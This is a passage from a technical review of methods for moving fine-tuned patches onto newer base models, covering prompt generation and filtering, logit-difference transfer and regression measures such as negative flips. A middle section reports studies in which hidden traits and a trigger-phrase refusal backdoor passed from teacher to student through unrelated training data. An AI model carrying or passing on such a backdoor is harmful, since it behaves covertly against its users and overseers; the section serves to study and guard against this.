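That comparison used on-policy training throughout, so it doesn't show that on-policy training is better for facts. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that, on two sets of questions about documents, training on the student's own text was consistently weaker than training on the teacher's. The gap was widest where the document contained things the student couldn't guess. If the student gives a new chief executive's name a probability of one in a million, it will almost never write the name, so a teacher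 that scores only the student's tokens will almost never reward it. For new facts, the developer should probably include training text that states the answer.

### Generating prompts with Trans-LoRA

A developer can rarely list the scope of a large patch by hand. If the patch's training data is also gone, the developer has to generate prompts that resemble the ones it contained.

Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, have the new base write the prompts from five examples of the task. They add a filter called a discriminator, an adapter that learns to tell real training inputs from generated ones. It answers yes or no to the question of whether an input came from the dataset, and its training maximises

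average over real inputs of log P(yes|x) + average over generated inputs of log P(no|x)

When the base model is upgraded, the method keeps each generated prompt for which P(yes|x) is greater than P(no|x), until it has as many prompts as the original dataset had examples. The old patched model then answers these prompts, and the method trains a new adapter on the answers.

The reason for filtering is that the old patched model probably gives its best answers on inputs like those it trained on. To test this, Wang and colleagues moved adapters from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 27 reasoning tasks, with different prompts:

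| Prompts | Average accuracy on the new base (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (unpatched new base) | 37.85 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 37.32 |
| The five examples only | 39.82 |
| Generated, unfiltered | 41.95 |
| Generated, filtered | 43.41 |

The old patched model scored 43.32. Generating prompts gave most of the gain, and filtering added about 1.5 points. Random Wikipedia text didn't help, although it had worked well when Qin and colleagues transferred a film-review classifier. The results probably differ because a classifier can assign a sentiment to any passage, while an encyclopedia paragraph doesn't contain a logic puzzle to solve.

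Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the new patched model beat both the old patched model and the unpatched new base on average in every collection of tasks. This standard is easy to meet when the new base is much stronger than the old one. On MMLU, the old patched model scored 45.89 and the unpatched 13B model 53.72, so the transferred adapter added only 1.37 points to reach the final 55.09. The main results also don't include an adapter trained on the new base with the real data, which would show how much performance was lost by using generated prompts instead.

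Generated prompts can have the right format but make no sense. In a BBH task about ambiguous pronouns, the generator wrote questions for which none of the listed answers was correct. Giving it 15 examples instead of five produced more sensible questions and raised performance on that task by 13 per cent.

Training the discriminator requires the original data, so the developer has to do it while that data still exists.

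### TuneShift-KD's perplexity rule

TuneShift-KD, by Guan and colleagues, also starts from five examples but needs no discriminator. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes 20 more examples like them, and the method discards GPT-4o's answers and keeps only the prompts. The old patched model and the unpatched old base each answer every prompt. Write y_f for the patched model's answer and y_b for the base's. The method keeps a prompt if

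PPL(y_f) < 1.5 ≤ PPL(y_b)

The patched model computes both perplexities. A perplexity of 1.5 means that it gives each token a probability of about two thirds on average (the geometric mean). If it gives the three tokens of its own answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.16. If it gives the three tokens of the base's answer 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the perplexity is about 2.55, so the method keeps the prompt. It then draws five of the kept examples, asks for more, and repeats until the set is as large as the original dataset.

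The rule removes prompts where the patch made little difference or the patched model has low confidence. Guan and colleagues compared it with other rules on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. Gemma is a family of open models from Google. The scores are percentages.

| Test and upgrade | New base | No filter | Both answers likely | Neither likely | TuneShift-KD's rule |
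|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B to 7B | 40.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 44.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B to 13B | 27.9 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 30.1 |
| MBPP, Gemma 2B to 7B | 37.8 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 51.2 |
| MBPP, Llama 2 7B to 13B | 36.9 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 30.2 | 40.2 |

Without a filter, distillation made the new model worse in every row. In three of the four rows, the teacher was weaker than the student. For example, the patched Gemma 2B solved 15.2 per cent of GSM8K, while the unpatched Gemma 7B solved 40.0 per cent. Most of that teacher's answers were wrong, so keeping only its confident answers may have helped mainly by removing errors. An old patched model that is clearly better than the new base within the patch's scope would make fewer errors for the filter to remove.

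Guan and colleagues report larger gains for TuneShift-KD than for Trans-LoRA on all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. They took Trans-LoRA's figures from its paper because the code for training its discriminator hadn't been released. The unpatched new bases' scores differ by up to a point between the two papers, and the two methods used different prompt writers. When Guan and colleagues had the new base write prompts, as Trans-LoRA does, the prompts had very little variety. TuneShift-KD's stronger prompt writer could account for some of its lead.

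The method also needs the unpatched old base model, but GSM8K accuracy still rose by 3.8 points when another general model replaced it.

### Choosing prompts and tokens with TiTok

TiTok, by Jung and Kim, has the old patched model write both the prompts and the answers. It generates twice as many examples as it needs and scores every answer token by how much the old adapter raised its log probability (the excess). It then averages the excess over each answer and keeps the half of the examples with the highest averages. Within those, it trains on the top k per cent of tokens in each answer:

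loss = − Σ I(yᵢ) · log S(yᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

I(yᵢ) is 1 for a selected token and 0 for the rest. Jung and Kim set k to 70 in most of their tests.

The new model averaged 45.8 per cent on BBH across four transfers when trained on all the tokens of randomly chosen examples. Selecting only tokens raised the average to 46.3, selecting only examples raised it to 47.0, and selecting both raised it to 48.3. In a separate test from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored 48.2 when trained on the top 20 per cent of tokens, 47.6 on a random 20 per cent, and 46.8 on the bottom 20 per cent, compared with 46.9 for the unpatched model. This ranking supports the method, but training on random tokens produced more than half of the gain from training on the top tokens, and each figure comes from a single run.

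Jung and Kim also tried replacing the generated prompts with real ones in a headline-writing task. TiTok with generated prompts raised the ROUGE-L score from the unpatched model's 10.1 to 14.3. Using articles from a different user kept most of that gain, with a score of 13.6, but using prompts from another task, writing titles for research papers, kept less than half, with a score of 12.0. This test moved the adapter to a fresh copy of the same Mistral model, so it measures the effect of the prompts without an upgrade. When the adapter was moved from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, the gain with generated prompts was much smaller, from 11.0 to 12.0.

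### Heirloom's comparison of prompts and filters

Chen and colleagues compared several of these options using the same upgrades and training procedure. Their public prompts were film descriptions from other users' data. For the self-generated prompts, the new base wrote 512 film descriptions, each to fit a given tag or pair of tags, covering all 15 tags and 105 pairs. Chen and colleagues also adapted the Trans-LoRA and TuneShift-KD filters to choose 512 prompts from a separate pool of 2,048. The table gives the change in movie-tagging accuracy from the old patched model, in percentage points.

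| Prompts | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 public | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| 128 public | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| 512 self-generated, unfiltered | −1.3 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| 512 chosen by the Trans-LoRA filter | −1.3 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| 512 chosen by the TuneShift-KD filter | −4.6 | −4.9 | −3.3 |

Public prompts beat unfiltered self-generated ones by 0.2 to 1.3 points, except in the product-rating task, where the lead was 4.0 points on the Qwen upgrade and 2.6 on the Phi upgrade. Each generated review was written for a single score, so the set had no equivalent of the tag pairs, which cover films that fall between two tags.

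Chen and colleagues measured the filters' effect by rerunning the unfiltered version with the same teachers. The Trans-LoRA filter changed accuracy by +0.2, 0.0 and +0.6 points, all within the margin of error. The TuneShift-KD filter lowered accuracy by 3.1, 2.8 and 1.2 points, although the interval for the last figure includes zero.

These results don't refute the original papers, because the settings differ in several ways:

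| | Original method | Chen and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-LoRA: prompts come from | Five real examples | The names of the labels |
| Trans-LoRA: prompts kept | Those with P(yes) above P(no) | The 512 with the highest P(yes) |
| TuneShift-KD: patched model compared with | The unpatched old base | The old base with a general tagging adapter |
| TuneShift-KD: prompts kept | Those that pass the 1.5 threshold | The 512 with the largest gap in log probability |
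| TuneShift-KD: pool | Grows from the kept prompts | Fixed at 2,048 |

Only 51 to 70 per cent of the prompts that the adapted TuneShift-KD rule kept would have passed the original thresholds. The filtered prompts also came from a different pool than the unfiltered ones, and Chen and colleagues didn't test a random choice from that pool, so the pool could explain part of the difference.

The task probably matters as well. Generated maths problems can be unsolvable, and a weak teacher will often answer valid ones wrongly, so there are many bad examples to filter out. There are fewer in the film task, because generated film descriptions are nearly always usable and the personal teacher was far better at the task than the new base model.

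The TuneShift-KD filter may also do harm here, because it selects the films on which the user's taste differs most from the general model's. If a user tags some comedies "dark comedy" and the student is trained only on those, it may apply the tag to every comedy. The student can learn where the preference stops from films on which the two models agree, much as it can learn the limits of an edited fact from near misses.

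The Trans-LoRA filter had a different problem. Its discriminator ranked a real film description above a generated one 91 per cent of the time on the first upgrade and more than 99 per cent of the time on the other two. Since it could distinguish nearly all the candidates from real descriptions, picking the most realistic ones may not have brought the set much closer to the user's films. Guan and colleagues had raised a related objection, that a discriminator trained to reject generated prompts may accept only a narrow group of them.

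Real prompts from the same task look like the best first choice for a developer with no stored inputs, and using more of them should help. Filtering seems most useful when the old patched model makes many mistakes or the generator produces many invalid prompts.

### Triggers that nobody recorded

A selection rule can only choose among prompts that someone has collected or generated. If a patch responds to a rare trigger, such as the recalled battery, the developer may never ask the old model about it.

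Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction p of generated prompts. The chance that N independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)^N

If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a set of 512 prompts has about a 95 per cent chance of missing it. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once, and one example may not be enough to teach the behaviour. If the trigger is an arbitrary product code, a generator that has never seen the code will almost certainly not produce it.

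Filters help only if the prompt pool already contains the trigger. If it does, TuneShift-KD and TiTok would probably give a battery prompt a high score, because the old adapter changes the answer. A discriminator may still reject the prompt if the trigger was rare in the original data. Agreement with the old model on held-out prompts doesn't reveal a missing trigger either, because those prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

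None of these studies tests a behaviour that is rarely triggered. They measure average accuracy on common inputs, which would barely change if the new model lost a behaviour needed once in 10,000 requests. Developers can best protect against this by listing the special cases when they make the patch, with at least a few prompts for each. They can often keep these prompts even if they have to delete the training data, because the prompts can be written without any customer's details.

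## How can the patch be separated from the old model's other habits?

Distillation trains the new base to match the old patched model's whole answer, but only part of that answer comes from the patch. The rest comes from the old base, including its outdated facts and weaker reasoning. A student that copies its teacher closely may therefore lose some of the improvement that justified the upgrade, as happened when Guan and colleagues distilled a patched Gemma 2B into Gemma 7B without filtering the prompts.

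A developer who can run the old base with and without the patch can also measure what the patch changed and apply only that change to the new base.

### Adding the difference

For an input x and a possible output y, the new log-probability is

log p(y|x) = log p_new base(y|x) + [ log p_old patched(y|x) − log p_old base(y|x) ] − log Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The bracketed term is the patch's effect on y. Without logarithms, the formula multiplies the new base's probability of y by the factor by which the patch raised or lowered the old base's probability.

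Suppose a patch raised the old model's probability of refusing a certain kind of request from 0.2 to 0.8. The odds of refusing (the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering) rose from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16. The difference method multiplies the new base's odds by 16, whereas plain distillation trains the new model toward a probability of 0.8, regardless of the new base's own probability.

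| New base's probability of refusing | After adding the difference | Target of plain distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The best result depends on what the patch was for. If the model should always refuse the request, 0.94 is better than 0.80, and 0.46 is a failure. If the request is borderline, a model at 0.94 may refuse too many legitimate users. In the last row, the new base's developer has apparently already made the same correction, so adding the difference applies it twice. Plain distillation suits a personal adapter that balances several plausible film tags, because the user wants to keep the old patched model's probabilities.

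The difference has a clearer advantage over plain distillation outside the patch's scope. Suppose the old model gives the right answer to a chemistry question with probability 0.3, with or without the patch, and the new base gives it with probability 0.9. The bracketed term is zero, so the new base stays at 0.9. Plain distillation on that question would pull the probability down towards 0.3.

The method can also separate the patch from the old base's errors within a single answer. Take the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, with invented probabilities for three possible replies:

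| Reply | Old base | Old patched model | New base | New base plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Paris (correct) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The patch trained the old model to reply with a place instead of a year, but the old model can't reliably pick the right place. The new base has learned the right place, though it often replies with the year. Adding the patch's difference to the new base makes it reply with a place while keeping that knowledge. Plain distillation would also train the new model to match the old model's uncertainty about Paris.

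Subtracting the old base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights removes only the habits the old base already had. If the fine-tuning data contained wrong answers, or if instruction tuning made the model slightly worse at general knowledge, the difference includes those effects too and transfers them to the new model.

### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

Researchers published this method in 2023 and 2024, mainly as a way to avoid fine-tuning very large models. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call it emulated fine-tuning. They derive it by treating a fine-tuned model as the best compromise between earning a reward r and staying close to its base:

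maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL( model ‖ base )

The solution multiplies the base model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Any fine-tuned model has this form if the reward r is β times the log of the ratio of its probability to the base's. Keeping that reward and replacing the old base with the new one in the second term gives the formula above. The result is a good compromise only if the old patch's reward is still right for the new base.

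Calculating Z exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time and rescale at each step. Generating each token takes one pass through the large model and one through each of the two small models.

In one experiment, researchers combined large base models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families with the fine-tuning difference from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, and used GPT-4 to count factual errors in the answers. On average, the combination closed nearly 70 per cent of the gap in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large fine-tuned one. The measure is noisy, since GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained any error.

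A transferred patch can make very unlikely tokens too probable. Suppose a patch raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a factor of 100. If the new base gives that token a probability of 0.005, applying the factor raises it to about a third after renormalization, even though the two estimates behind the factor were probably poor. Mitchell and colleagues tried leaving the large base's predictions out of the calculation for tokens that the small fine-tuned model considers unlikely. Errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at the mildest setting but rose to about 0.35 at stricter ones, so the filter helped little in their tests.

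Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, apply the same formula to logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and call it proxy-tuning. They added the difference between Llama 2 7B's chat and base versions to the 70-billion-parameter base:

| Test (per cent) | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B base plus difference | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
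| GSM8K, mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that the method closed an average of 88 per cent of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version. Results varied widely between tests, and manner carried over better than mathematical skill. The method closed only about half of the gap in mathematics, but it beat the chat version on the last test, which raised the average.

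Programming was harder still. With a difference taken from a 7B model specialised in Python, the 70B base solved 70.7 per cent of the HumanEval problems within ten attempts, compared with 68.9 per cent for the 7B specialist alone and 89.2 per cent for a specialised 70B model. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the combination scored 50.6, below the small specialist's 53.6. A developer should therefore compare the combined model with both the old patched model and the new base, because keeping the old one may be better for some tasks.

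The bracket in the formula can also be multiplied by a strength setting, α. In the refusal example, α = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 16, which raises a new base's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues found that raising α made answers on TruthfulQA steadily more truthful, but that answers were most informative at α = 0.4, probably because a strongly tuned model declines to answer more often.

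Running the three models in turn made generation about 2.4 times slower at 13B and 1.5 times slower at 70B. If the patch is a LoRA adapter, a developer needs only one copy of the old model's weights, because switching the adapter off turns the old patched model into the old base. This saves some memory, but generation still requires the extra passes.

Both papers mostly combine models of different sizes from one family, so they are indirect evidence about upgrades. A larger model in the same family was typically trained on similar data, while a new release may have different knowledge, a different style and some of the patch's behaviour already.

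### Portable Reward Tuning

Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, aim directly at the replacement of old base models. Their method trains the bracket itself. During the original fine-tuning, the base stays frozen and a second network r learns the correction:

patched output = softmax( log p_base(·|x) + r(x, ·) )

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training uses ordinary labelled examples and the usual loss, and r starts as a copy of the base's weights. When a new base arrives, the developer replaces the old one and leaves r unchanged. Generation then needs one extra model, compared with two for emulated fine-tuning.

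With r trained on Llama 2 7B and applied to Llama 2 13B, each token took 27.8 milliseconds, compared with 39.8 for emulated fine-tuning and 26.0 for the 13B base alone. The saving over emulated fine-tuning was smaller when the extra models were small. From Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B, each token took 22.7 milliseconds with r, 24.4 with emulated fine-tuning and 17.1 with the 8B base alone.

Chijiwa and colleagues tested real updates as well as changes of size. They applied a correction trained on Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2.5 models, and also tested image models retrained on newer data. They report accuracy comparable to emulated fine-tuning. They also prove that if the old and new bases have a KL divergence of at most ε, the two patched models differ by at most a multiple of √ε, provided that the correction isn't extreme for any output. The proof covers bases that already make nearly the same predictions,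 where the risk was low anyway, and it doesn't show that the patched new base will perform well.

A correction trained on the 1-billion-parameter Falcon3 lowered the HumanEval scores of the 7B and 10B versions. Chijiwa and colleagues note that training had barely improved the 1B model's programming, and they suggest that the correction therefore acted as noise on the larger models. A correction that did not help the old model is a poor candidate for transfer.

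Like Trans-PEFT, the method helps only a developer who uses it when making the patch. It also requires running a second model for as long as the patch is in use.

### Working around the shared vocabulary

All three methods add numbers token by token, so the models involved must share a vocabulary. After most generation changes they don't.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining the models' predictions for the next byte instead of the next token. It added the difference in predictions between OLMo 2 1B Instruct and its base to the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family. The combination consistently beat both the Llama base and the small OLMo model.

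Tasks with fixed answers need no such conversion. Liu and colleagues steered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the difference between a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the original, adjusting only the probabilities of the letters A to D in a multiple-choice news quiz. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, but the test was favourable because they had trained the Llama model on articles retrieved for the same questions.

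A developer can also avoid running extra models in daily use by training the new adapter to match the combined distribution. For each prompt, the developer records the probabilities from the old patched model, the old base and the new base, then combines them with the formula to get the target. In the film-tagging task, this would take 15 numbers from each model per film. The adapter could then learn the user's taste without learning the old base's misreadings of film descriptions. The recent transfer methods TiTok and TuneShift-KD use the difference between the old patched model and the old base only to select training data, and still train on the old model's answers.

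### Traits that pass through unrelated text

So far, the unwanted habits have been visible in the teacher's answers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

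The filter rules out mentions of cats in the data, so the signal must lie in which numbers the teacher chose. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues had earlier traced it to the few positions where the teacher with the trait and the same model without it predict different digits, and found that removing those positions from training eliminated the effect.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original study as finding that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. If so, the effect would be a minor concern for most moves to a new model generation.

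Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even with a shared base. It was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B originally named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training with a rank-32 adapter on numbers from a teacher model prone to naming wolves, it named them in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

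Their title calls the effect an artefact of LoRA, which may go too far. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses. The effect's fragility is only partly reassuring for someone moving a patch, because distillation after an upgrade often involves training a LoRA adapter and then using it with the same system prompt.

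Subtracting the old base wouldn't necessarily remove the trait, because this cancels only what came from that base and leaves anything that arrived with the patch.

### Which hidden properties pass to the student?

Mansurov and colleagues compared two hidden properties. They fine-tuned some teachers on benchmark questions to give them extra knowledge, and gave others a backdoor that made them refuse whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise. They then trained students on 3,000 examples that contained nothing from the benchmark and no triggered refusals. The examples were either number lists or answers to general questions, and the student learned either from the teacher's text alone or from its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

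The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across four students from the Qwen and Gemma families. The last row uses the trigger that transferred best.

| Property | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Answers, text | Answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on GPQA | +3.2 | +1.9 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Score on ARC-Challenge | +2.4 | +1.9 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| Refusals when the trigger appears | +0.4 | +4.3 | +0.4 | +56.8 |

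Students trained on text barely acquired the backdoor, while students trained on probabilities for general answers acquired much of it. The trigger in the last row consisted of words common in the training prompts, which probably helped the backdoor transfer. In the same setting, the other three triggers still gave an average refusal rate of about 22 per cent, well above the untrained models' rate of about 3 per cent.

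This is probably because a sampled answer shows only one choice at each position, and the teacher's choices look normal without the trigger. The full probabilities also include small shifts towards refusing that never appear in the text. This makes it harder to choose a training target after an upgrade. Matching probabilities preserves more of a wanted patch, perhaps including some of a rare special case that the developer forgot to put in the prompts, but it may preserve an unwanted conditional behaviour just as well.

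The evidence that benchmark knowledge passes through number lists is weaker. The GPQA test has 198 four-option questions, so a gain of 3.2 points is about six questions, and the untrained students scored barely above guessing. Most results also come from a single training run. As a control, Mansurov and colleagues trained their smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, on number lists from a teacher that hadn't trained on the benchmark. The student's GPQA score rose by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points when the lists came from the benchmark-trained teacher.

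The ARC-Challenge results give better support, because the control teacher's number lists lowered the same student's score by 2.6 points, while the benchmark teacher's raised it by 6.3. The Gemma students showed almost no change, which Mansurov and colleagues attribute to scores that were already high. A simpler explanation is that their Gemma teacher had no improvement to pass on, since its own score fell from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent after training on the benchmark.

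The Qwen3-0.6B student learned from a larger model, so the two didn't share weights. Animal preferences seem to transfer only between models with a shared base, but if the ARC result holds up in repeated runs, some broad properties can pass through unrelated text without one.

### When the new base was trained from the old one

A refresh falls between these cases because the student usually starts from weights that descend from the teacher's but no longer match them. If shared weights help traits transfer from teacher to student, a refresh is more likely to cause unintended transfer than a generation change is, although it is easier in most other respects.

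These experiments don't show how much more. Nief and colleagues start the student from the teacher's own base, and Mansurov and colleagues use either the same base or a smaller model from the family. Neither measures how quickly the effect fades as further training separates the two bases. Chen and colleagues distilled personal adapters across a real refresh, but they judged the results by tagging accuracy and negative flips, which wouldn't reveal a change in an unrelated preference.

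A developer can check for inherited habits by distilling into the new base twice with the same prompts and settings, once from the old patched model and once from the old base without the patch. The developer then tests both students and the untouched new base on questions outside the patch's scope. Changes that appear in both students come from the old base or from the extra training. Using the difference between the old patched model and the old base as the training target, or adding a penalty for drifting from the new base, may reduce them. Changes that appear only in the patched model's student probably came with the patch. Subtracting the old base can't remove those, so the developer has to correct the patch or train against the unwanted behaviour.

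## Which training objectives prevent regressions?

Moving a patch to a new base model can cause errors on prompts within the patch's scope that the old patched model answered correctly. It can also damage the new base's abilities outside that scope. Plain distillation trains only on the patch's own prompts, so its loss doesn't penalize damage outside the patch's scope.

### A loss with two reference models

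A developer can protect both by comparing the student S with a different model in each place. If T is the old patched model and N is the untouched new base, the combined loss is

loss = average of KL(T ‖ S) over in-scope prompts + λ · average of KL(N ‖ S) over other prompts

The patch term teaches the student the old behaviour, and the retention term penalises it for departing from the new base on other inputs. Both terms come from published methods, but combining them for an upgrade is a synthesis that no published study appears to have tested.

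The retention term is easy to add because it requires prompts but no labels. N is the student with its adapter switched off, so the developer doesn't have to load another model, and N and S share a tokenizer even after a generation change. N and S are identical when training starts, so the term begins at zero and grows only if the adapter starts to affect unrelated prompts.

The weight λ on the retention term sets the balance between applying the patch and preserving behavior on unrelated prompts. Suppose the new model applies the patch with strength s, from 0 to 1, and half of the effect also appears on unrelated prompts. If the patch term is (1 − s)² and the retention term is (s/2)², the total loss (1 − s)² + λ(s/2)² is lowest at s = 1/(1 + λ/4).

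| λ | Strength of the patch in scope | Leak onto other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

If λ is too small, the student learns the patch but applies it where it doesn't belong. If λ is too large, the student stays close to the new base and barely learns the patch.

A real network has far more than one adjustable number, so it can learn to apply the patch to some prompts and not others. This makes the trade-off milder, provided the training prompts show where the patch's scope ends. Prompts just outside that scope, such as the question about Austria and NATO, belong in the retention term along with a sample of ordinary requests.

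### Counting negative flips

To choose λ, the developer needs a measure of regression, and average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the old patched model answers 800 of 1,000 test items correctly and the new model answers 850 correctly:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 710 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 140 | 60 |

Accuracy rose by five points, but 90 answers that users could rely on are now wrong. These 90 are called negative flips, and the 140 corrected answers positive flips.

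Researchers report the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divided the number of negative flips by all items, which gives 9 per cent here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divided it by the items the old model got right, which gives 11.25 per cent. Heirloom's flip rates also use this smaller denominator, so they look higher than rates calculated over all items.

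A more accurate new model has fewer negative flips simply because it makes fewer errors. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. In the example, the new model is wrong on 15 per cent of all items. If the errors were independent, it would also be wrong on 15 per cent of the 800 items the old model got right, which is 120 flips. There were actually 90, so the relative rate is 75 per cent.

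Flips occur even when average accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, yet they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images.

Neither rate counts a change from one wrong answer to another. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that these changes matter because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. If the new model gives a different wrong answer on 25 of the 60 items that both models get wrong, their broader measure rises from 9 to 11.5 per cent.

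Developers can set a limit on negative flips instead of only penalising them. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, did this when teaching a model that answers questions about images to choose "none of the above" when no listed answer fits. A small classifier scored each question, and the system replaced the model's answer if the score fell below a threshold. At the default threshold, the system correctly abstained on 92 per cent of the unanswerable questions but lost 298 previously correct answers out of 5,626 answerable questions. With a threshold chosen to keep losses within 0.5 per cent on separate calibration data, it lost eight correct answers and correctly abstained on 74 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

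The developer can choose λ the same way: train with several values, reject any that cause too many negative flips outside the scope, and pick the remaining value that causes the fewest inside it.

### Learning without Forgetting

The retention term has a precedent in image recognition. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach a classifier a new task without the training images for its old one. They ran the original network on the new task's images and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old task's labels. They then added a new output layer and trained the network on

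loss = (new-task loss) + λ · (distance from the recorded old-task probabilities)

Training updates all the weights but keeps the recorded probabilities fixed. Before comparing the recorded and current probabilities, the method takes the square root of each one and rescales each set to sum to one. This turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so less likely labels count for more.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on the old and new tasks. Freezing the shared layers keeps the original old-task accuracy, so that column is the baseline for measuring losses on the old task. Joint training uses the old images and labels as well as the new ones.

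| Old task to new task | Shared layers frozen | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to bird species | 57.0 / 52.5 | 50.9 / 57.0 | 54.7 / 57.7 | 55.3 / 56.6 |
| Places (scenes) to bird species | 51.7 / 22.5 | 43.3 / 35.8 | 47.9 / 34.8 | 50.2 / 36.3 |
| ImageNet to handwritten digits | 57.1 / 98.5 | 47.0 / 99.3 | 49.8 / 99.3 | 57.0 / 99.3 |

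On the first pair, the method avoided more than half of the loss from fine-tuning. On handwritten digits it avoided little, because matching the network's responses to pictures of digits does little to preserve its responses to photographs. A retention term likewise does little to preserve responses to requests unlike its prompts, so the prompts should resemble the requests that people will send.

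"Learning without Forgetting" (Li and Hoiem) uses the same images to teach a new task and to preserve the model's outputs on old tasks, which is possible because each task has its own output layer. A language model uses the same output layer for every task, so training it to match the new base model on a prompt the patch is meant to change would work against the patch. The developer therefore needs one set of prompts for learning the patch and another, outside the patch's scope, for matching the new base.

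*In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) disputes many researchers' view that Learning Without Forgetting fails over long series of tasks. With a suitable architecture and standard image augmentation, the method outperformed the newer methods in the paper's comparison.

### Focal distillation

Yan and colleagues designed focal distillation to reduce negative flips when a new image classifier replaces an old one. It matches the old model everywhere but gives extra weight to examples the old model classified correctly:

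loss = (ordinary task loss) + Σ [ α + β · (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0) ] · D(new, old)

D measures the distance between the two models' outputs, and the version that worked best is half the squared distance between their logits. The old model's outputs stay fixed. The method needs labelled examples, both to compute the task loss and to tell where the old model was right. The two models can have different architectures.

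In their simplest test, Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice on ImageNet and treated the second run as the update. The old model's error rate was 30.24 per cent.

| α | β | New model's error (per cent) | Negative flips (per cent of all items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47 | 2.35 |
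| 1 | 10 | 30.44 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55 | 6.94 |

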